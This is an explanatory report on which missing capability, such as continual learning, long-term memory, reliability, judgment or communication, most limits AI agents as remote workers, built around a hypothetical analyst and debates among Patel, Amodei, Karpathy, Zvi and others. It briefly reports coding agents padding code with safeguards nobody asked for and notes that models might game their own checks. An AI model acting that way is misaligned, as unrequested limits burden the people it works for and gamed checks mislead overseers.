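# Which missing capability most limits AI agents as remote workers

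## What a remote job requires and what agents are said to lack

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a browser, files and programs to carry out a task. A remote worker is a person whose whole job happens through a computer, as an employee or a freelancer. Agents have so far replaced few people outright, although they can now open the same files, run many of the same programs and send the same messages as a remote worker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February review of research on general-purpose AI, judged that agents could finish a variety of software tasks with little oversight but could not yet handle the range of complex tasks and long-term planning that full automation of many jobs would require.

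Researchers disagree about what AI agents lack, but they often name five capabilities: continual learning, long-term memory, long-horizon reliability, judgment and taste, and communication. An ordinary employee uses all five in her first month.

### A first month at work

Ruth, a hypothetical junior analyst, works from home for a small consultancy. On her second day her manager writes, "Can you pull something together on why renewals fell? Client wants it Thursday." The message leaves out what counts as a renewal, which quarter he means, and whether the client expects slides or a memo. Ruth asks about the definition and the format, but not the quarter, because the client's latest email makes it clear.

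A remote worker finds three spreadsheets with nearly the same name on the shared drive, and a colleague tells her which one is current. She exports the remaining figures from a billing system where the export button is two menus deep. Halfway through, she notices that her regional totals don't add up to the national figure. She finds that some customers were counted twice, corrects the error, and sends fourteen slides.

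Ruth's manager returns her first deck with two comments: the client can't stand pie charts, and the reason renewals fell, which is all the client wants to know, doesn't appear until slide nine. The next week Ruth makes a second deck for the same client, without pie charts. The following week she writes a memo for a different client and puts the answer in the first line, though nobody told her to. By the end of the month her manager, who spent an hour on the first deck, skims her work for five minutes and forwards it.

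Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a typical office worker who by mid-morning is juggling a client report, a budget, a slide deck and a backlog of email, all dependent on one another, while developers still evaluate models one task at a time. *The Agent’s First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under some of these conditions. The agent acts as a corporate intern who receives two to six tasks in each simulated scenario, some with hard deadlines. The starting instructions leave out things the work needs, such as a manual or a password, so the agent has to search the files or ask simulated colleagues. Software marks each stage and returns comments. Because a program generates new tasks from templates, memorising earlier answers doesn't help, and the agent has to apply the general lesson.

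### Agent, scaffold and context window

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. If an agent had Ruth's job, the model would receive the manager's message and write a command, perhaps one that lists the files in a folder. Ordinary software would run the command and add the result to the model's input text. The model would read the result and write the next command, repeating this until it produced a final answer.

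The software surrounding the model is called the scaffold. It gives the model its tools, files, instructions and working loop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the assembly of the agent before the first message and "harness" for the software that runs afterwards. Elsewhere the two words often mean the same thing, and this report uses "scaffold" for both.

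Engineers build scaffolds around their guesses about what a model can't do alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added resets. Such guesses become outdated as models improve. This makes it harder to tell why an agent failed at a job, since the cause may be an outdated scaffold or a missing program even when the model can do the work.

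The context window is the text and images a model can attend to at one time. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on early agents at OpenAI, compared it to working memory in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that what a model picked up in training is more like a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. If the manager pastes the client's style guide into the window, the agent can use it directly.

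A model's context window is finite, and quality drops well before it is full. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's recall as text accumulates, and attributes it partly to the design of the models, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) can attend to every other. With *n* tokens there are *n*² pairs, and by Anthropic's account the model handles those pairs less well as their number grows. Everything in the window is also lost when the session ends, unless something has saved it. *Long-running Agents*, by the engineer Addy Osmani, repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened before.

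Engineers commonly work around this in two ways. In compaction, the model summarises a nearly full context window and starts again from the summary. In note-taking, the agent writes to a file outside the window and reads it back later. Both methods require choosing what to keep. Patel (2025) complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won improvement they had made together because the summary left out the reason for it.

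### The five proposed gaps

Communication is the ability to ask for what is missing, report progress and trouble, and fit one's work to other people's. Ruth showed it on the second day when she asked two questions and rightly decided not to ask another. Some of the difficulty may lie outside the agent. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that when staff there connect ChatGPT to the office chat, people dislike getting requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would gladly do the same work for the coworker.

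Long-horizon reliability is the chance of finishing a long task without an unrecovered error. Ruth's double-counting of customers was not an unrecovered error, because she caught it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that lose track of their progress as tasks grow longer, and notes that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail a whole task. Researchers often track this reliability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

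Judgment and taste mean knowing what good work looks like when the brief does not describe it, and choosing accordingly. Even with every figure correct, Ruth's first deck would have been poor because the client had to read nine slides to reach the point.

Long-term memory is the ability to store facts and events from earlier sessions and recall them when needed. *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives two examples of assistants without it: a programming assistant that forgets which version of an interface the team adopted last week, and a planning assistant that can't recall what happened around an earlier meeting.

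Continual learning is getting better at a job from experience in it, with the improvement lasting beyond the session. Ruth's two corrections show how this differs from memory, though people often confuse the two. To leave pie charts out of the second deck, she only had to recall a fact about one client. To open a memo for a different client with the answer, she had to work out the general problem with the first deck and apply that lesson where no stored fact told her to. An agent that could recall every comment it had ever received could keep following client preferences indefinitely and never become a better analyst.

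*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on sequences of professional assignments, writes learning as an update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's parameters (the numbers set in training); *s* is whatever the scaffold keeps between sessions, such as notes and saved procedures; *e* is the latest experience and feedback; and *U* is the process that turns experience into a changed agent. An agent can learn by changing *s* while θ stays fixed. For example, saving a note about pie charts changes *s*. The aim is to improve later work, but the rule doesn't specify whether a change does so.

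*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the path from saving a note to doing better work into four steps. The note has to survive, and the agent has to be able to find it, use it, and get a better result by using it. A stored note can fail at the second step if newer notes push it so far down the search results that the agent never sees it. The paper also proposes testing learning directly by giving the same task to an agent with its accumulated memory and to a copy with that memory wiped, then comparing the results.

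Papers define memory and learning differently. *MemTool* (2025) counts learned skills as a kind of long-term memory, and *From Memory to Skills* (2026) uses "factual" and "experiential" memory for what others would call memory and learning. *Continual Learning Exam* counts a user's preferences as something an agent can learn, so the pie charts would count as learning there too, provided the later deck was better. Despite these differences, recalling something remains distinct from doing better work.

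### Why five may be too few

Studies of failed work also point to perception. Ruth could see that two bars on a chart overlapped and could find the export button behind the menus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models often do badly at basic spatial tasks such as counting the objects in a scene. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi thought that missing context and the details of operating a computer were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence was, especially outside programming.

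Another candidate is self-checking, an agent's ability to find and fix faults in its own output. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in a reply to Patel that models are worse at this than people, at least when the check must be robust enough that a model can't game it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers gave planning, production and evaluation to separate agents, which suggests that they regard checking as a distinct problem. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, discusses memory, continuous learning, judgment and insight, but its author admits to not knowing what is missing.

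The candidates also overlap in practice, because different missing capabilities can lead to the same mistake. Suppose an agent in Ruth's job sends the client a second deck full of pie charts. Perhaps nothing saved the manager's comment, or the agent saved it but didn't look it up, or read it but didn't connect it with this deck. An agent with better taste might have avoided pie charts anyway, one that communicated better might have asked, and one that checked its work might have caught them before sending.

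### Substitution and assistance

An agent substitutes for a person when it does work that the person would otherwise be paid for, and assists when it helps the person do that work. Patel gives a small example from 2025. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his automatic podcast transcripts, but he couldn't get it to improve over time or learn his preferences, so he kept paying a human to do it.

Supervision makes it harder to tell whether an agent can replace a worker. If Ruth's manager has to spend an hour correcting every deck an agent makes, the agent has moved work from Ruth to the manager, and the firm may still want Ruth. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect a similar shift even with agents that do very well on current tests of professional tasks, with people spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and verifying. Those tests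 supply a single fixed prompt and grade a single set of outputs, while human work often involves long exchanges to settle the goal and give feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore think progress on the tests points more to better assistants for isolated tasks than to drop-in replacements for whole jobs.

### The binding constraint

The binding constraint is the shortfall whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would most increase the substitution of agents for remote workers. It may not be the most common fault in an agent's work. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails 90 of 100 projects. Sixty of the failures contain a damaged file, but 55 of those also have another fatal fault, so fixing the files would save only five projects. Forty of the failures involve a misread brief, and in 25 of them that is the only fault, so fixing this rarer problem would save 25 projects.

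A low test score can also mislead because it doesn't measure how much a job uses the ability or how cheaply a firm can work around its absence. An agent with no memory loses little in one-off projects where the client supplies everything, and a well-kept client file might give it much of what Ruth remembers. The hardest research problem also isn't necessarily the constraint. Scientists might need many years to make models learn as people do, and agents might take over a good deal of remote work in the meantime.

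In a single job, each of the four could be a different weakness. An agent in Ruth's job might make formatting mistakes most often and score lowest on recalling old meetings. Its inability to learn from experience might be the deepest scientific puzzle about it, while the firm keeps paying Ruth because the agent never asks what "renewal" means. The answer will also vary between jobs and change as the agent improves. Once it asks good questions, another weakness will matter most. Economists have mathematical models of how much a single weak ability can limit the value of the others.

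### What each kind of evidence can show

Experts are good at proposing candidates and explaining how each might hold agents back, but argument alone can't measure how much each one matters. The experts also rely on the jobs they happen to know, which are often programming and, in Patel's case, podcasting. Ability tests show that a capacity is weak without showing how much the weakness affects performance in a job. Economic theory identifies when one weak ability would limit everything else, but researchers still have to find out which ability that is.

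Evidence from finished work comes closer to identifying the capability that most limits agents. Tests built from real freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, the main example, show which faults make a deliverable (the files handed to the client at the end) unacceptable. Grading by experienced professionals also shows whether the work meets the standard of the trade. Both methods can count faults, but a count alone doesn't show which fix would make the most projects acceptable, and self-contained projects don't test whether an agent can learn over a month on the job. Measurements of task length show how long tasks can get before agents' success rate drops, but they don't explain the drop.

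Controlled experiments, usually in a simulated workplace, can isolate the effect of one change, such as switching an agent's memory on or off, or giving or withholding feedback. Observing firms shows what work employers actually hand over to agents, but it doesn't separate the agents' ability from price, law, habit and the kind of dislike that Brockman described.

The trial that most closely matches the definition supplies a missing ability from outside. For example, a person clarifies the brief or gives the agent complete notes on the client, and the researcher counts how many more projects the agent then completes acceptably. Even this trial may supply more than one ability at a time, since a person who writes good notes uses judgment in choosing what to include.

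## What researchers and practitioners say is missing

Patel's complaint about his podcast transcripts comes from a June 2025 essay, and much of the later debate responds to it. He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips worth posting and help him write. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these tasks are short, self-contained and involve only text, so they ought to suit a language model better than almost any other office work.

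### The argument from practice

He thinks raw intelligence matters less in an employee than people assume, and that employees are valuable because they build up context, look into their own failures and collect small improvements as they repeat a task. His editors, for example, became very good by noticing what the audience responded to and what excited him, and adjusting their work, without anyone designing exercises for them.

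In his account, a model improves within a session but keeps none of that improvement afterward. When he drafts an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions become good after he rewrites those paragraphs and shows it the rewrites. He can rewrite the model's instructions, but he can't give it the general feedback he gives an editor and expect better work next month.

Patel explains why written instructions can't make up the loss by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and gives notes on what went wrong to a new pupil who has never played. However good the notes become, no pupil will play Charlie Parker from reading them. AI companies can also teach models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts its parameters according to the score of each attempt. But somebody has to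 build a practice environment and a scoring rule for each small part of the job, and Patel doubts that models will soon build good ones for themselves.

He therefore thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, models would automate many tasks but less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He put even odds on there being an AI by 2032 that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

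Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, accepted most of this but disputed the date in a comment under the essay. Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces the comment. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research once it writes code better than any person. An advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 would then arrive within months. Before AI can learn this flexibly, he expects clumsier versions in which companies retrain their models every week, and then every day, on data from real work.

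### Skills that belong to one company

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying suppliers for practice environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. He found this hard to reconcile with forecasts of human-level AI within a few years. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, teaching them Excel in advance is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

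One answer is that teaching a skill once to every copy of a model is more efficient than having each copy learn it again at each customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but objects that most jobs also need skills that only one company uses. He illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work lately involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

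Patel thought the reply missed what makes the biologist useful. The biologist can pick up a skill from a colleague's comments and some practice, and carry it over to the next task. Custom training would have to fit the way her lab prepares slides, but the next lab prepares them differently, and she will have some other small task tomorrow. Suppose a training run costs $5,000 and replaces three hours of her time a month at $60 an hour. It would take more than two years to pay for itself, and the lab might well have changed its methods by then.

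This argument depends on cost, so cheaper training would weaken it. In his June reply to Patel, Greenblatt had already guessed that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples from the job) with a little reinforcement learning would fix the podcast tasks, and that an agent could probably run the process itself. AI companies just hadn't made it an easy-to-use feature. Besides weak self-checking, the only other real handicap he saw was that models learn less than people from each example, which matters most when feedback is scarce. He thinks both are differences of degree and are shrinking.

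The following February, Patel (2026), in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the puzzle of practice environments. Amodei said that his company wants a broad range of them, rather than coverage of every skill, because broad training has produced abilities that nobody trained for. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on anything else. Its successor learned from a broad range of internet text. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it roughly continued the pattern though it had never seen that problem. If training for office work generalizes in the same way, a model with enough practice in simulated offices might need little training in a real one.

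Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is much less sure of that kind of carry-over. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise far worse than people do. He described asking a model to fix a bug and watching it introduce a second one. When he pointed out the second bug, the model apologised and brought back the first. He compared models to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours and will probably have a worse career than a student who did well after a hundred hours. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever also agreed with Patel about continual learning.

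His diagnosis is more fundamental than Patel's, and if it is right, updating models on the job would help less than hoped. An agent in Ruth's position might remember the comment about slide nine permanently and still bury the answer in the next client's memo.

### Whether notes could be enough

Zvi thinks Patel gave up too early. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style during a session, he could save a collection of them and load it at the start of every session. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, a comment in the code could explain why the optimisation is there. Zvi also rejects the saxophone comparison. Unlike the teacher in that comparison, a user can provide notes running to hundreds of thousands of words, restart the model from the same state as often as they like, and build tools for whatever it can't do. Firms also spend years training people, and hardly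 any have put that effort into one agent, since a better model will be out in a few months.

Patel's hundred hours of attempts show that a keen user working alone couldn't get a 2025 model to do an employee's job, but they don't rule out success with a serious engineering effort. Zvi says he could solve the problem with a team, but a podcaster won't put together a team just to replace one editor.

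*When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that agents learn by keeping notes while the model's parameters stay fixed, which it calls "prosaic" continual learning. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", which stay in the context window from then on. It also writes long documentation of what it did and learned, and saves this to disk, where later sessions can search it. The post uses made-up but deliberately cautious figures to estimate how long the window would last. If the window holds a million tokens, half of it is kept free for the current task, and the agent does ten tasks a day that each add a thousand tokens of memories, the space for memories would fill up in 50 days.

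(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At a thousand tokens of new memories a day, the context window would last 500 days. The author supposes that by then the company will have released a better model, which will take over the notes, compress them and carry on.

Agents already keep notes like these, with mediocre results. The post attributes this to the difficulty of writing good notes, since a model has to distinguish what it learned on the job from what it learned in training, then predict how a fresh copy will read the note. Using notes is also hard. The author finds that one model, Kimi K2.5, brings up old notes in conversations where they are irrelevant. The author proposes training for the skill directly, by scoring an agent partly on how well later copies perform with its notes. Most of the copies' tasks would be similar to the original, but some would be unrelated, so that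 the copies learn when to ignore the notes. The author says they have not tried this.

The scheme needs long context windows, and people disagree about how fast those are coming. Patel told Amodei that windows had stayed in roughly the same range since the jump to 128,000 tokens in 2023, and that longer ones suffer from context rot. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts their growth at thirtyfold a year, with models getting much better at using them, though Epoch AI warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms. Amodei called it an engineering problem. Quality is likely to drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with a long one.

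He also said that models really do learn within their context window, though this learning is a little weaker and shorter-lived than a person's. A million tokens would take him days or weeks to read. He thought this learning and broad training might be enough to produce most of the economic value, perhaps trillions of dollars a year, without agents learning on the job as employees do. Anthropic is also working on on-the-job learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

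In August, Patel (2026) repeated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that agents can't do whole jobs as well as people if all they can do between sessions is write text files, just as an infinite line of beginners, each leaving notes for the next, would never produce one who played the saxophone well at the first attempt. But he now writes about continual learning as something on its way, and spends most of the essay on what will follow from it.

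The two sides disagree about how much of a job people can write down. A note can record a client's preferred language or an instruction such as "put the answer first", which would have been enough for Ruth's memo. An editor's sense of where a conversation drags is much harder to put into words, though an agent could store and study a hundred of the editor's past cuts. The saxophone comparison makes Patel's case look stronger than it would for remote work, because playing a saxophone is a bodily skill that leaves nothing to read, whereas remote work leaves files. Nobody in this exchange has measured how much office work is hard to write down, and neither Patel nor Zvi reports trying the obvious experiment of loading the saved rewrites into a new session.

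### Other candidates

Researchers often name continual learning first when asked what AI still lacks, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a LessWrong essay. Greenblatt would not put it first for most useful tasks. When he replied to Patel, agents working alone on software couldn't match a person given three hours, which he attributed to their being bad agents or confused. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours. The person does bring years of earlier practice, but an agent that fails this early has some problem other than forgetting what it learned last month.

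Amodei told Patel that the lack of reliable computer use was one of the things blocking deployment of AI agents. Scores on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary desktop software, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but he thought they had to rise further before firms could depend on agents. Asked when an AI could match a video editor with six months in the job, he described one that would watch the old interviews, read what people said about them online, go through the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. On this view, an agent that used a computer reliably could look up most of what a human editor learns slowly. Patel reasonably replied that his transcript tasks don't require computer use, and he still hires people to do them.

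They also disagreed about programming, where agents have got furthest. Amodei said that when people complain about Claude Code, its lack of a year's experience at the company isn't high on the list. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage because the code serves as a memory that anyone can read. Amodei thought this supported his view, because if reading the code replaces six months of settling in, the context window supplies what a newcomer would have to learn. Programming suggests that an agent with good records can do without much learning on the job, but many jobs don't have good records.

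Patel counts computer use as a separate shortfall. His test is whether an agent can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing everyone who owes an invoice. In June 2025 he gave even odds that an agent could do this by 2028. He argued that the internet has no large store of recorded screen work to train on, and that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can score the result. Zvi answers that a tax return breaks down into small steps, nearly all common and easy to check, so developers can train agents on each step and verify the results.

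Karpathy gave a longer list in his October 2025 interview with Patel. He said that agents lack intelligence, deal poorly with anything other than text, can't use a computer well enough, and don't remember what people tell them. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade. He also made the best case for reliability, drawing on his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before, which would explain why an agent can look nearly ready for years.

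Fewer people name judgment as the main missing capability, but Karpathy comes close in his account of writing *nanochat*, a compact program for training a small chat model. Coding agents kept mistaking his unusual design for the standard one and padded the code with safeguards he didn't want. Their code might well have run, but they had misjudged what sort of program he was writing. Amodei says his one lasting doubt is about a related problem, work that is hard to verify, such as writing a novel. Training works best when a program can score the result, and nobody has a reliable way to score taste. He is still nearly certain that skill at checkable work will carry over to work that is hard to verify, and says Anthropic already sees this happening.

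Nobody in these exchanges names communication as the main gap, but several of their examples depend on it. Patel's tax agent has to chase people for invoices, and Amodei's video editor has to interview the staff. Zvi assumes that an agent in 2028 will be able to stop and ask the taxpayer about an odd item, as an accountant would. To do that, the agent must first notice that the item is odd, which is harder than asking about it.

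The question was still open in July 2026. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who follows AI forecasting, named the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive. He found that the best attempts to measure this gap were still odd experiments, such as a real café and a shop managed by AI.

### Missing capability or slow adoption

All of these diagnoses assume that agents replace few workers because they lack something, but the reason could instead be that firms are slow to adopt them. Patel rejected that explanation in June 2025, when he wrote that "too stodgy" managers were not the reason large companies were holding back, and in December he called it "cope". He borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled, enterprising immigrants join the economy right away, so a new kind of worker doesn't have to wait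 decades. An agent should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that has vetted one copy has vetted them all. Firms hire people even though every hire is risky. If agents were as capable as people, he says, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them, but AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times too small for that.

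Revenue is an unreliable measure of this, because an agent can cost far less than the person it replaces. If an agent did $50,000 worth of an employee's work for $500 of computing, the AI company would record $500 in revenue.

Amodei told Patel that slow adoption was real and gave Claude Code as an example. Any developer can set it up easily, but individual developers and start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company has to complete legal and security reviews, and its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan for 3,000 developers. Both groups are buying the same product, so a missing capability can't easily explain the delay, although the delay is a matter of months. Amodei also said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and that nobody has human-level AI yet, so he and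 Patel disagree less than the word "cope" suggests.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Zvi writes that he has hardly ever disagreed with Patel more. He asks what would happen if nobody ever released another frontier model. If missing capability were all that limited the use of AI, its use would level off roughly where it is now. Zvi instead expects that people would automate most of today's white-collar computer tasks within ten years, as they learned what the existing models can do. Patel forecasts that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go. Both could be right, because Zvi is counting tasks and Patel is counting employment. A firm could give an agent an employee's first drafts and arithmetic and still employ her.

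The two explanations, slow adoption and a missing capability, are also harder to separate than either side acknowledges. Suppose a firm spends a year writing down what its staff know so that agents can use it. This is slow adoption, but the firm needs the year only because agents can't pick up the knowledge by working there.

### How much the testimony is worth

These accounts have an advantage over most formal tests because the people giving them use the systems constantly and know whole jobs. Patel saw his editors improve over months while his tools didn't, which a one-afternoon test would not reveal. But he is one employer with a few unusual tasks, and Karpathy's best examples come from one program and one car company. Amodei sees far more users, but he sells the product, and most of what he describes is programming.

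Even careful users can misjudge how much AI helps them. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped them up, when they had become about 20% slower. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%. Zvi found that estimate too low to believe and put his own speed-up at more than 500%. All three figures could be right, since these people use different tools for different work, but one person's impression is a poor guide to how much AI will help with someone else's job.

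The terms also mean different things in different sources. Patel uses "continual learning" to mean nearly everything that makes an employee better with time, including a feel for what an audience likes. *When Memories Get Good* deals mainly with keeping the right information available, and Greenblatt with how much a learner gets from each example. So someone could accept the case for notes and still agree with Patel about editors.

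Patel himself gives a reason to be careful with any such list. He writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that the work involved more than he had realised. He predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made great progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but people will still be doing much of the knowledge work because AI will lack some other ability that he can't yet name.

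## Why ability tests score long-term memory at zero

Experts who name a missing capability draw on the jobs they know, while an ability test checks a model on every item in a fixed list, whether or not anyone has complained about it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a test, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. The zero is good evidence that the model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that can take notes, or about which weakness prevents agents from doing the most work.

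### Ten abilities worth ten points each

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI about as capable as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by applying factor analysis to more than a century of test results. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and treated each group as the sign of a shared ability.

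The test leaves out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill and gives each of the remaining ten abilities 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
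| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number given two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that can't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
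| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

This profile is jagged, with some abilities far above human level and others far below. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of those points came from long-term memory storage.

The test is a set of task descriptions that anyone can apply by hand. Many of its points have pass marks, which can turn a partial ability into a zero. To earn the four retrieval points for not inventing facts, a model must invent them on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary by one of the paper's authors and a journalist, reports that GPT-5 did so on more than 30%, so it earned none of the four. A lower pass mark could have given it some credit there, but no pass mark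 would have helped with storage, because of the way the test works.

### What the memory test requires

The ten storage points cover nine tasks in three groups.

Associative memory, worth four points, is the ability to link previously unrelated things. Two points are for links between text, sound and images. A tester might introduce several invented people, or play several voices with a name for each, and later ask who is who. Another point is for following a user's preferences without a reminder, such as using the Oxford comma or signing formal emails differently from emails to a partner. The last point is for carrying out a procedure the user has taught, such as cleaning up a certain type of dataset in three fixed steps.

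Meaningful memory, worth three points, tests memory of the gist of a 3,000-word story, the gist of a film, and past conversations, including which of two subjects the user brought up first. Verbatim memory, also worth three, requires the model to exactly reproduce a short text such as a phone number or a limerick, name at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words while adding few that weren't on it, and redraw a diagram.

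Most of these tasks impose a delay of "48 hours' worth of experiences", but the delay is a week's worth for preferences and the data-cleaning procedure. The tester must then ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. GPT-5 scored zero in all three groups. The only explanation Hendrycks and colleagues give is that both models lack appreciable long-term storage.

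Models score zero because each new session starts with the same parameters and an empty context window, and the test's ban on tools appears to remove any notes a scaffold would keep. When the tester asks for the phone number on Friday, the model is in the same state as before it saw the number on Wednesday. The score would be zero whether the delay was five minutes or a week, so it doesn't measure how fast a model forgets or how well it chooses what to remember.

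The rules are less clear about memory features built into a product. ChatGPT was already saving facts about its users when GPT-5 came out, and its memory feature is meant to store facts like "I no longer work at X; I work at Y", one of the paper's own examples. The appendix on memory doesn't mention these features, so a tester could reasonably count them as external tools and switch them off, or count them as part of the system and leave them on. Readers can't tell from the published zero which the testers did.

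An agent with a notes file could plausibly pass many of the tasks. Preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short texts and word lists are worth six of the ten points, and most of them would fit in a few lines of text. The agent would still have to consult the file without being prompted. The other four points depend on voices, faces, films and diagrams, where GPT-5 would probably lose marks because of its weak vision, even with good storage. Earning all six points would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 63. This is only a guess from the task list, but it suggests that much of the zero comes from testing the model without a scaffold.

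### Long contexts as a substitute for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues base that decision on what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another. This can make the system look more general than it is. Their main example is using a long context window in place of long-term memory. If a programmer pastes an entire codebase into the window, the model seems to know the project, but the programmer has to paste it in again next time. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task builds up days or weeks of context. They give no measurements of where it starts to fail.

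Their second example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. This helps with facts the model can't recall reliably, but they think it also hides the lack of a memory that grows out of the model's own experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can change while the rest stay fixed.

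The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* disputes the distinction between abilities and contortions. It calls GPT-5's zero on memory unsurprising, since the model's tools were turned off. It also asks why chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, doesn't count as a contortion too, since it uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic and GPT-5 was free to use it during the test. The post argues that the rules assume any general AI must be a single self-contained unit like a human mind, which would exclude an equally capable system made of several parts.

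Taking away a model's tools makes sense if the aim is to find out what it can do by itself, just as a doctor testing a patient's memory would take away the patient's notebook. But a firm deciding whether to replace a remote worker with an agent doesn't care where the agent keeps a client's preferences. The worker has a notebook, a calendar and a searchable inbox, and no employer would judge her memory without them. A useful test of whether an agent could replace her would therefore let both of them keep notes.

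Some users already find that notes help a lot. When the analyst Ben Thompson wrote that current language models don't learn continuously, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) replied that their memory is now so good that it is almost indistinguishable from learning. His programming agent had built up seven megabytes of small text files about him and his work. At roughly four characters per token, that is well over a million tokens, so the agent can't load all the files into a million-token window at once and has to search for what it needs. This is one satisfied user's impression, and he doesn't report checking whether the agent's work got better, but later experiments on agents with memory tools do test for improvement.

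### Whether memory needs a breakthrough

Khoja and Hiscott assessed how large an advance each ability where GPT-5 lost points would need. They distinguish ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They expect ordinary research and engineering to be enough for everything except long-term storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough.

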